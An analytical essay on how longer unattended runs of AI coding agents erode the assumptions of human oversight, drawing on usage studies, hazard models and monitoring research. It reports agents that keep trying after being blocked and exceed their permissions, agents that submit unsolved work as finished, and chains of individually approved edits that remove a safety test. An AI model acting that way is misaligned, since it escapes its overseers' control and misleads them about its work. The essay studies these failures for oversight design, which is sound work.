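|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6% | 2.77 | 3.77 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.69 | 1.69 | 2.36 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.4% | 5.55 | 6.55 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 8 | 25% | 1.39 | 2.39 | 3.35 |

Under the same settings, the new model reduces human touchpoints from 3.77 to 1.69 per task and increases the work between them from 1.06 to 2.36 hours. The model's time horizon has quadrupled, but the work between touchpoints has only a little more than doubled because a human still has to approve the merge once per task.

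When tasks are longer, that approval covers more work. With the old model, moving from four-hour to eight-hour tasks only raised the average uninterrupted stretch from 1.06 to 1.22 hours, because the agent kept needing help. With the new model, the same change raises it from 2.36 to 3.35 hours. The upgrade therefore lengthens the stretches directly and also gives developers more reason to assign longer tasks, which lengthens them further.

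If developers always choose tasks as long as the model's horizon, the number of touchpoints stays at 1.69 per task as the horizon grows. With a 16-hour horizon and 16-hour tasks, each touchpoint would cover 9.45 hours of work, four times as much as with a four-hour horizon and four-hour tasks.

The formula also shows how a limit that rarely took effect can start to do so often. Suppose the firm's spending limit stops a run once the agent has done work that would take a person about eight hours. The old model would have got that far without help in one of 256 attempts, and the new one does so in one of four. The firm's safety case also relied on developers dealing with questions and failures during most tasks. They did so in about fifteen of every sixteen tasks with the old model, but now do so in only half.

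### Where the calculation breaks down

Ord proposed constant hazard as a first approximation and has since given it up. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the chance of success over t hours is exp(−(t/c)^k). The constant c sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k for AI models clustered around 0.6. Agents would then do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones. METR's original results are also consistent with a falling hazard, because the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while constant hazard predicts about three times.

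Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that such a curve cannot show what happens inside a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The average success rate is then about 45% on four-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant hazard, the rate would be 20% on eight-hour tasks, but it is 36%, because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. The hazard therefore appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

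Zhao gets around this problem by comparing two runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a four-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of an eight-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, the hazard is rising. In METR's older data, Zhao found signs of a rise for all five of the strongest models, using pairs of runs from different batches. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed, the sign of a rise disappeared for all ten of the strongest models. The repeated runs never gave evidence of a falling hazard. The method assumes, among other things, that a long task resembles a short one that continues for longer, which METR's data cannot confirm. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents in production decision-making, also concluded that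 the hazard accelerates.

Whether the hazard rises or falls during a task is therefore unsettled, and it affects the size of the result for the billing firm. For the same four-hour task and two horizons, assuming that a developer's help does not restart the clock, the new model multiplies the work per touchpoint by about 1.5 if k is 0.6 and by almost 4 if k is 1.5, compared with 2.2 under constant hazard. Unattended stretches get longer in every case, and this is the part of the conclusion that deserves confidence.

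Averages also don't show how unevenly failures are spread across tasks. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent, given tasks about as long as its time horizon, always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm using such an agent might see many tasks completed without any questions, while a few take up most of a developer's week.

A firm can't infer its own r from a published horizon. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so nobody has to ask what a customer meant or who has the password. Horizons also differ by field. METR estimates that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen than for software. A task's length may not predict its difficulty either. On one set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between the model's success rate and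 a job's price, which should roughly track the hours involved. The billing firm would get a better estimate of r by dividing the number of conditional touchpoints in its records by the hours of work those records cover.

This estimate still leaves out failures that nobody notices, because they produce no touchpoint. The calculation so far assumes that every unresolved problem reaches a person, so a equals 1. Suppose instead that nine in ten of the old model's unresolved problems reach a person, but only half of the new model's do, because its errors are subtler or it asks less often. On a four-hour task, the old model leaves 2.77 unresolved problems, of which people deal with 2.50 and miss 0.28. The new model leaves 0.69, of which people deal with 0.35 and miss 0.35. The agent is much more competent and conditional touchpoints have fallen by 86%, but a quarter more faults reach the merge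 approval unnoticed.

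## What measurements of working agents show

The billing calculation predicts that a better model under fixed settings will work longer between touchpoints. Records of real use do contain longer runs and fewer interventions, but most come from two companies that sell agents, and in nearly all of them the users, tasks and software changed along with the model.

### The longest turns in Claude Code

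In its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions, from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that this happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

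An extreme percentile such as the 99.9th depends heavily on who is using the product. Suppose a group of enthusiasts produces all the long turns, and 10% of their turns exceed 25 minutes while 5% exceed 50. If the group accounts for 1% of all turns, the 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes. If its share grows to 2%, the percentile rises to 50 minutes, even though users' habits and the model haven't changed. An influx of beginners lowers the percentile and can hide a real increase in turn length.

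A 45-minute turn could also include several human approvals, because Anthropic doesn't list approving a single action among the events that end a turn.

Anthropic doubts that better models explain the whole rise in how long the agent works, because the rise was smooth across model releases. If capability alone determined working time, one would expect a jump at each launch. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving.

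This is a good argument against the idea that capability alone caused the rise immediately, but a weaker one against a delayed effect. Users don't all switch models on launch day, and the published line is a seven-day average, which blurs any jump. Users may also need weeks to discover that a new model can handle bigger jobs. A sudden improvement in the model could therefore produce a gradual rise in turn length.

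Separating the turns by model should help tell these apart. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* does this with Claude Code records from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software that measures engineering work. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th-percentile turn stayed at about 70 to 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, it started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April 2026. Jellyfish concludes that the new model extended how long agents can run, but 90 minutes is within the old model's range. The lower start does fit its suggestion that users need time to explore a new model. The spike is harder to attribute to the model, because the first people to try a new release are probably not typical users.

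The Jellyfish data come from outside Anthropic, so their comparison of the two models is a useful check on Anthropic's argument. However, the turn times include idle periods. One agent was recorded as running for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Jellyfish also found that humans were active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. These supervision figures add little, because Jellyfish defines a turn as the stretch between human inputs, so a long turn contains little human activity almost by definition.

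### Fewer interventions among Anthropic's staff

A single company's employees are a more stable group than a product's whole user base. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) used 200,000 transcripts to compare how the company's staff used Claude Code in February and August 2025. On average, the longest unbroken chain of tool calls in a transcript rose from 9.8 to 21.2 calls, and the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

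The second figure is more impressive because the tasks had become harder, and one would expect harder tasks to bring more questions from the agent, not fewer. Average complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, where 1 is a basic edit and 5 is expert work lasting weeks or months. Tasks near 3.2 included fixing a fault in how a program loads its modules, and tasks near 3.8 included building a system that stores results for reuse.

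The longer chains may partly reflect a change in tasks, though. The share of transcripts in which staff used Claude to build new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share for design or planning from 1.0% to 9.9%. Building a feature presumably takes more consecutive actions than explaining a piece of code, whichever model does it. Anthropic acknowledges that the new mix may reflect how teams chose to use Claude as well as improvements in its abilities.

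In the later study, Anthropic reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the company's own staff's most challenging tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures can't be joined to the earlier series because the two evidently count different things. The earlier figure for August is 4.1 human turns, while the later one is 5.4 interventions.

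Among the usage data, this is the best evidence that better models reduce human involvement. Success doubled as interventions fell, and it probably would not have doubled if Claude had merely stopped asking questions. However, the two figures describe different sets of work, because the success rate covers only the hardest class of task, while the intervention count is an average across all sessions. Claude also judged which sessions succeeded. During the same period, Anthropic kept improving the product, and its staff gained four more months of practice.

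Staff intervened less often without handing over whole jobs. Of the 132 engineers and researchers whom Anthropic surveyed in August 2025, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. A year later, METR spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR research still advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence, which is a good reason to prefer counts of interventions to people's impressions of an agent's independence.

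### What experience does to the figures

An agent can become more independent as its users get used to it. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking for permission each time, in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Turning on auto-approval is a change of setting, so permitted autonomy rose along with realized autonomy. A firm that lets individual developers choose this setting could easily mistake the increase for an effect of a new model.

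Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, but longer turns also leave more time for an interruption, so a higher rate per turn doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate per hour of work.

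The experienced users may also differ from the beginners in ways other than experience. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Such people may have been inclined from the start to let an agent run.

In its June 2026 study, Anthropic followed about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user sent about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made over 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do.

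In the raw figures, an expert's prompt led to about 140% more actions than a novice's. After Anthropic controlled for factors such as the user's occupation and the task's estimated value, each step up the five-level expertise scale was associated with only 9% more actions, or about 41% over the whole scale. Much of the apparent effect of expertise came from other differences between the sessions. A raw comparison between two models could be just as misleading, because people choose which model to use and what to use it for.

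The mix of tasks also changed over the same seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the estimated value of an average session rose by 27%. Human involvement varies with the task. In Anthropic's February study, people were involved in 87% of the tool calls that customers' agents made on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved. If a firm's developers take on more complex tasks, people may therefore be involved in a smaller share of the agent's actions even if the firm keeps the old model.

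### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its figures that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, the autonomy they exercise can keep rising for months after the last upgrade, as users find uses for abilities the model already had.

Anthropic compares the length of turns in Claude Code with METR's time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic points out, only the second figure measures how long the agent ran. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person would do seven hours of human work in 42 minutes, so the longest turns may not fall short of the horizon at all. At that speed, the median turn of 45 seconds would be seven and a half minutes of human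 work, far below the horizon. But many turns are presumably short because the user wanted something small, which isn't evidence of mistrust.

The size of the overhang also depends on the success rate a firm requires. Few firms would say a model can "handle" tasks it fails half the time. The billing firm might want a 95% success rate before it stopped checking on the agent, which would make its overhang much smaller, or zero.

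The Jellyfish data offer a rough test of whether users were steadily using more of what the model could already do. If they were, the longest turns should have lengthened while the model stayed the same, but with Opus 4.6 they were flat for about two months. Two months is short, and the data come from different companies at a later date. An overhang remains a reasonable idea, though nobody has measured its size.

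### How far METR isolates the model

METR's tests avoid most of these difficulties because there are no users and every model attempts the same tasks. The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

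The models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For the billing firm, the long horizon is therefore a better guide to how well an agent will do work that tests can check, such as correcting a total, than to how well it will interpret a vague refund policy.

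METR has kept the scaffold fairly constant, but not perfectly. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that most models ran in one scaffold, which METR modified slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. Starace adds that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less for the others. Getting the best performance out of a model in this way is called elicitation, and METR regards its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds because better elicitation might raise them. If the newer models received more tuning than the older ones, some of the measured improvement is due to the engineers' work, and if they received less, the trend understates how much the models improved.

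Uneven tuning could shift one model's horizon considerably, but it is much less likely to explain growth from about five hours to about a week, even allowing for changes in the task set. METR's results are therefore good evidence that the models themselves have become more capable, but not that people step in less often.

### Long tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its own researchers use coding agents. From January to July 2026, the agents' success rates generally rose across several bands of task difficulty, which OpenAI defined by how long a human would need. But in the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged success, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

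We can compare this with METR's figures using the constant-hazard model. Under that model, an agent with a five-hour horizon would complete a six-hour task without help 44% of the time, and an agent with a forty-hour horizon would do so 90% of the time. OpenAI's figure is close to 44% and far below 90%. Some of the gap arises because the six months ended just as GPT-6 Astra came out, so the researchers had mostly been using older models. Researchers may also have stepped in when the agent didn't need help, because they had a new idea or preferred a different method that would have worked no better.

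OpenAI's researchers were also running a lot of agent work at once, and by mid-August their agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labor. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. So the volume of unsupervised work can rise even while agents often get help on the long tasks. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents produced.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such data as evidence that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal task horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results predicted. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messy.

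That explanation is probably correct, and METR's own results on judgment support it. But internal data can also understate improvement. Researchers who get a better model will probably give it messier six-hour tasks than before, so the success rate on six-hour tasks may barely rise even if the model has improved a lot.

### Changing the model and the scaffold separately

Until recently, researchers had few comparisons of several models in the same scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) selected nine sets of test tasks and found only two on which earlier work had run four or more of their chosen models in the same scaffold. They then carried out 21,730 runs with nine models, on tasks from programming to customer service.

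One of their observations is an example of a fixed setting whose effect depends on the model. A set of web research tasks comes with an instruction not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed this so cautiously that they declined to answer even after finding the right information, because they were unsure it was enough. If the billing firm's prompt contained a similar line, one model might hand back a task it had solved, while another submitted its solution for approval.

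Kapoor and colleagues also found that it is hard to keep a scaffold unchanged. When OpenAI stopped accepting a certain option in requests to its o3 and o4-mini models, several scaffolds broke, and someone had to edit them before the models would run. Some providers also replaced the model behind an existing name without notice. A firm could then have a new model without choosing to upgrade, and its own configuration would not show the change.

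The size of a scaffold's effect also varies with the model. In the comparison of three scaffolds on web and file questions, Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. On the harder questions, counting every attempt, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which seems roughly to fit the prediction. But when the runs spoiled by the software defect are excluded, Opus 4.7, the most capable of the Claude models, had the largest gap.

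This makes it hard to say what share of a change is due to the model. Suppose a team averages 4 touchpoints per task with its old model and scaffold. It would average 3 with only a new model, 3.5 with only a new scaffold, and 1.5 with both. Of the total fall of 2.5, the model alone accounts for 1 and the scaffold alone for 0.5. The remaining 1 occurs only when the two are combined, and there is no correct way to divide it between them. A firm that leaves its scaffold unchanged needs the figure for the model alone, which can't be calculated from usage data for a product that changes its models and software together.

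Changing an agent's settings can affect how it works as much as changing its model. On Badertdinov and Golubev's shared programming tasks, GPT-5.5 took almost the same number of actions as GPT-5.4 when both ran at medium reasoning effort, but raising GPT-5.5's effort to extra high increased its average from 24.2 actions to 43.4. Someone who compared GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort with GPT-5.4 at medium would attribute to the new model an increase that came almost entirely from the effort setting. The scaffold also made a difference: Opus 4.8 at high effort took about a fifth more actions in Claude Code than in a generic scaffold.

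### Why the model's share is still unknown

None of these comparisons changes only the model while also recording what people do.

| Comparison | Same scaffold | Same users | Same tasks | Records human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: longest turns | No | No | No | Partly |
| Anthropic: staff interventions | No | Roughly | No | Yes |
| Anthropic: staff transcripts | No | Roughly | No | Yes |
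| Jellyfish Research: turns by model | No | No | No | Partly |
| OpenAI: research tasks | No | Roughly | No | Yes |
| METR: time horizons | Nearly | No users | Mostly | No |
| Starace: three scaffolds | Yes | No users | Yes | No |
| Badertdinov and Golubev: successive releases | Yes | No users | Yes | No |

The uncontrolled factors bias the measurements in different directions. Users' growing experience, looser approval settings and scaffold improvements released in the same month all make a model upgrade's effect look larger than it is. New users make it look smaller. Harder tasks make it look smaller when measured by interventions but larger when measured by turn length, because they tend to take longer. The errors therefore may not cancel, and the raw figures may not even be an upper bound on the upgrade's effect.

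Better models probably caused some of the fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff. The success rate rose as interventions fell, and models improved over the same period in tests with a nearly fixed scaffold. The doubling in length of the longest Claude Code turns is much weaker evidence that better models increased autonomy, since a modest change in who uses the product could have produced it. In both cases, any estimate of the percentage due to better models would be a guess.

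### The experiment that would settle it

A firm could find out by assigning the model at random. At the billing firm, a developer would write each task before knowing which model will do it, so that nobody can adjust the task's size to suit the model. The scaffold would then give the task to the old model or the new one with equal probability. The firm would keep its software version, prompts, permissions, approval settings and effort level fixed throughout, and the same developers would work with both models.

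For every task, the firm would count configured and conditional touchpoints separately and estimate how many hours the work would have taken a skilled person. Somebody who doesn't know which model did the work should later check a sample of the finished changes for faults that nobody noticed at the time. Otherwise, a model whose faults went unnoticed would score as well as one that made none.

The number of tasks required is manageable if the effect is large. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each model needs about

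n = 7.84 (v₁ + v₂) / d²

tasks, where d is the difference in average touchpoints and v₁ and v₂ are the variances. Take the averages of 5.4 and 3.3 from Anthropic's staff. If touchpoints occurred independently, each variance would equal its average, and 16 tasks per model would do. Real touchpoints cluster in difficult tasks, so suppose the variances are five times as large. The firm would then need about 78 tasks per model, which a busy team might get through in a few weeks. Detecting a 10% fall from 3.3 would take about 2,300 per model, which is more realistic for a large company or the maker of a coding tool.

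Hiding the model's identity may not work perfectly. Badertdinov and Golubev found that an agent's configuration could be correctly identified out of 111 in 85% of attempts from a statistical profile of its actions, and developers who use an agent every day may learn to recognize it too. The two models would also work on the same software, so a bad change by one could cause problems for the other. Assigning each model separate parts of the program would reduce this problem but make the tasks less alike.

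This first trial deliberately excludes the effect of developers giving a better model bigger jobs. A second trial could assign each developer to one model for several months, tell them which one, and let them choose their own tasks while the settings stay fixed. Subtracting the first result from the second would roughly estimate how much of the change comes from people getting used to the model. The second trial would need many more developers because it compares different people with each other, but only it could show whether unattended stretches keep growing long after the upgrade.

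A working company can run controlled comparisons of this kind. The Wink trial compared the number of times engineers intervened with the number in a control group, although it varied the scaffold and not the model. Vendors could run a similar trial of a new model by releasing it first to a random selection of willing customers and changing nothing else. Anthropic could count the touchpoints in Claude Code, where it can follow a session from start to finish, but it has no reliable way to link the separate requests that customers' own agents send through its public interface. Only the firms that run those agents have the records.

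## Which assumptions about human oversight may stop holding

The billing firm has to decide whether its agent is safe before anyone runs such a trial. It wrote its safety case when the agent needed a person about once an hour. If the agent works unattended for longer, the safety case's assumptions about oversight can become false even though its text hasn't changed. The five assumptions below can fail for different reasons, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

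### A human sees the work often enough while it is under way

Developers saw half-finished work only because the agent kept needing their help. A developer who came to fix a failing test could also notice that the agent had misread the task. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent with the old model's one-hour horizon gets through an average of 1.35 hours of a four-hour task before a developer first appears. With the new model's four-hour horizon, it gets through 2.89 hours. Gulati and colleagues found that learning a missing goal 70% of the way through a task no longer helped. The chance that no developer has looked at the work by that point is 14% with the old model and 62% with the new one.

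The old arrangement was less reliable than these figures suggest, because a developer who only supplies a password may learn nothing about the agent's approach. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology firm run three tasks at once with an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed. The system had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

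Some participants also changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw partial results. A person who sees only the finished work loses the chance to revise the request partway through, even if the agent has made no mistake.

Software could check the intermediate work instead. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that a long-running agent never showed its user, such as an assumption it made because the requirements were incomplete. If a monitor found these choices reliably, it would matter less how often a person checks in, but the firm would then have to show that the monitor works.

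### The agent stops when it is blocked

The billing firm might count on the agent to come back to a developer whenever it can't proceed, but no setting guarantees this.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this assumption failing inside the company. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their environment. A new model, designed to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying and sometimes exceeded its permissions. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured this behavior. The company noticed it during limited, monitored internal use and paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added monitoring of whole runs.

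OpenAI trained the model for long tasks, so its persistence may come more from that training than from general skill. This case therefore can't isolate the effect of rising capability in an unchanged scaffold. It does show that returning to the user can be a behavior of particular models, and a firm may lose that behavior when it replaces them.

Persistence also creates more chances for something to go wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the hazard per opportunity separately from whole-task failure, because a longer run contains more opportunities. Suppose each attempt at a blocked step has a 1% chance of leading to something the firm would have forbidden. The chance of this happening at least once is about 5% for a model that gives up after five attempts and about 40% for one that makes 50. Real attempts are not independent, so the true increase could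 be larger or smaller.

An agent can also fail to stop in a less obvious way, by submitting work that it should have handed back unfinished. Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One of the models submitted work in every trial, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. A firm that relied on this model to say when it was stuck would have missed the failures.

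### Approving single actions is enough to judge the whole

The billing firm approves each change as a whole. A firm that uses Codex's strictest approval policy instead has a person approve most commands one at a time, and may assume that a run is acceptable if each action in it was approved.

OpenAI says that in a long run, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. This could easily happen without any bad intent when an agent works on billing software. The agent changes a rounding rule, updates the expected total in a test to match, and then deletes another test that now looks like a duplicate. Each edit is reasonable, but together they remove the only check on mid-month charges.

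A reviewer who judges each action separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. This problem gets worse when an agent works for longer stretches, because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of actions. Ten actions form 45 pairs, and 50 actions form 1,225. Nearly all of those pairs are harmless, but the reviewer doesn't examine any of them.

The monitor OpenAI added follows a run as it develops and can pause the session and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a replay does not always reproduce the original behavior and OpenAI published no detection rates. A commentary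 on the blog thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing access but objects that the safeguards mostly catch unwanted attempts without removing the model's tendency to make them. The objection seems fair, and it means oversight of this model still depends on how well the monitor performs.

Checking only the final result can also miss a faulty method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The answer fell within the accepted margin, but when the researchers read the procedure, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group instead of averaging each fly separately. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the same method could fail on the next set of flies.

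### A reviewer can follow the work delivered at once

With the new model, developers learn most of what they need to know about a task at the merge, instead of a little at a time as the agent asks questions.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about automated industrial plants, observed that operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who had to act at once had only minimal information. A developer whom the agent calls after hours of silence also has to reconstruct what has happened. Unlike a chemical process, the code can wait while the developer reads it, but the developer may not have time to spare. Jarmak notes that in large organizations reviewers were already scarce before agents began to produce changes.

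The record of a run can be long even when the task is small. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents had to find which two cities where American presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Summaries shorten the reading but don't reliably help people find errors. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge finished answers using different summaries. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable.

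A third study, also with 12 people, tested a new display built around the more successful list. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error. A study this small could miss a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a firm should not assume that a better summary will let its developers approve twice as much work with the same accuracy.

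An agent's success rate does not predict how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other needed 29.6%.

### A reviewer stays alert when errors are rare

The worry that people will stop paying attention to automated systems is an old one. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* drew on experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. It also argued that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The paper also warned that automatic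 control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of hand. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reports that complacency occurs when people are handling several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people who use agents have to pursue their own goals while judging whether the agent's actions are accurate and safe. The billing developers would be in this position if they did other work while the agent ran.

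In 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation, people generally did better on routine work with more automation, but worse when it broke down and they had to take over. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rank correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown. In the six experiments where the machine went from analyzing information to choosing actions, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline with more automation, but six of the 11 experiments that measured it found no decline.

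These results apply to coding agents only by analogy. The experiments varied how much the designers had automated, while the billing firm keeps its design and improves the model. They also measured how people coped with a complete breakdown, whereas a coding agent's most dangerous errors look like success. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, even a conventional plant. The billing firm can reasonably expect people to know less about work they no longer take part in, but it can't estimate how much less from these correlations.

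*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people, who each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks exposed, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. Although the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality, participants resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

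Participants' alertness seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The contrast is suggestive at most, because only six people faced the second sequence, and across the whole experiment people did about equally well before and after a visible failure. It fits an interview in which a regular user told the same researchers that they became "mindless" once the system was evidently doing a good job.

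The experiment may underestimate how well professional teams catch defects, since they know their own software and can take longer than a few minutes. Participants also caught more silent defects in the second half (51%) than in the first (28%), after they had seen how their earlier solutions turned out, so feedback or practice may help. On the other hand, four of the six tasks contained a defect, and a developer who sees one bad change in fifty has less reason to keep looking.

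If reviewers do become less careful as errors become rarer, they can cancel much of the model's improvement. Suppose one in five changes used to contain a silent defect and reviewers caught half of these defects, so 10% of changes entered the main version with a defect. If the new model halves the number of defects but reviewers catch only 9% of them, that share falls only to 9.1%. Both detection rates come from the small comparison above, so this example illustrates the danger but is not a forecast.

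### When fewer errors make up for longer stretches

One could argue that people don't need to watch a better model as closely because it makes fewer mistakes. It also frees some of their time. If answering a question takes a developer 15 minutes, the new billing model saves about half an hour per four-hour task, which the developer could spend reading the change before approving it. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee, but they accept that better agents fail less often.

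Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt agents more often than beginners do, which may be a sign that people adapt. However, Dissanayake and colleagues found no relation between experience with agents and success in catching silent defects. Programming skill did matter, with advanced programmers resolving 57% of these defects and beginner programmers 17%.

Whether fewer errors make up for longer stretches is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let u be the number of errors per hour of work that occur without bringing anyone in. A stretch of L hours then contains uL of them on average. In the billing example, L grows from 1.06 to 2.36 hours. For the number per stretch to stay level, u must fall to

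1.06 / 2.36 ≈ 0.45

of its old value, a reduction of about 55%. If u falls by only 30%, the firm has fewer errors in total, but each stretch contains 56% more of them.

The total number of errors is what matters if no error affects later work. But later work often builds on earlier work, so errors can spread, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls contamination. Suppose an error spoils everything that follows until somebody finds it at the next touchpoint. Errors that fall at random points each spoil half a stretch on average, so the spoiled work per hour is u × L/2. This amount also rises unless u falls by at least 55%.

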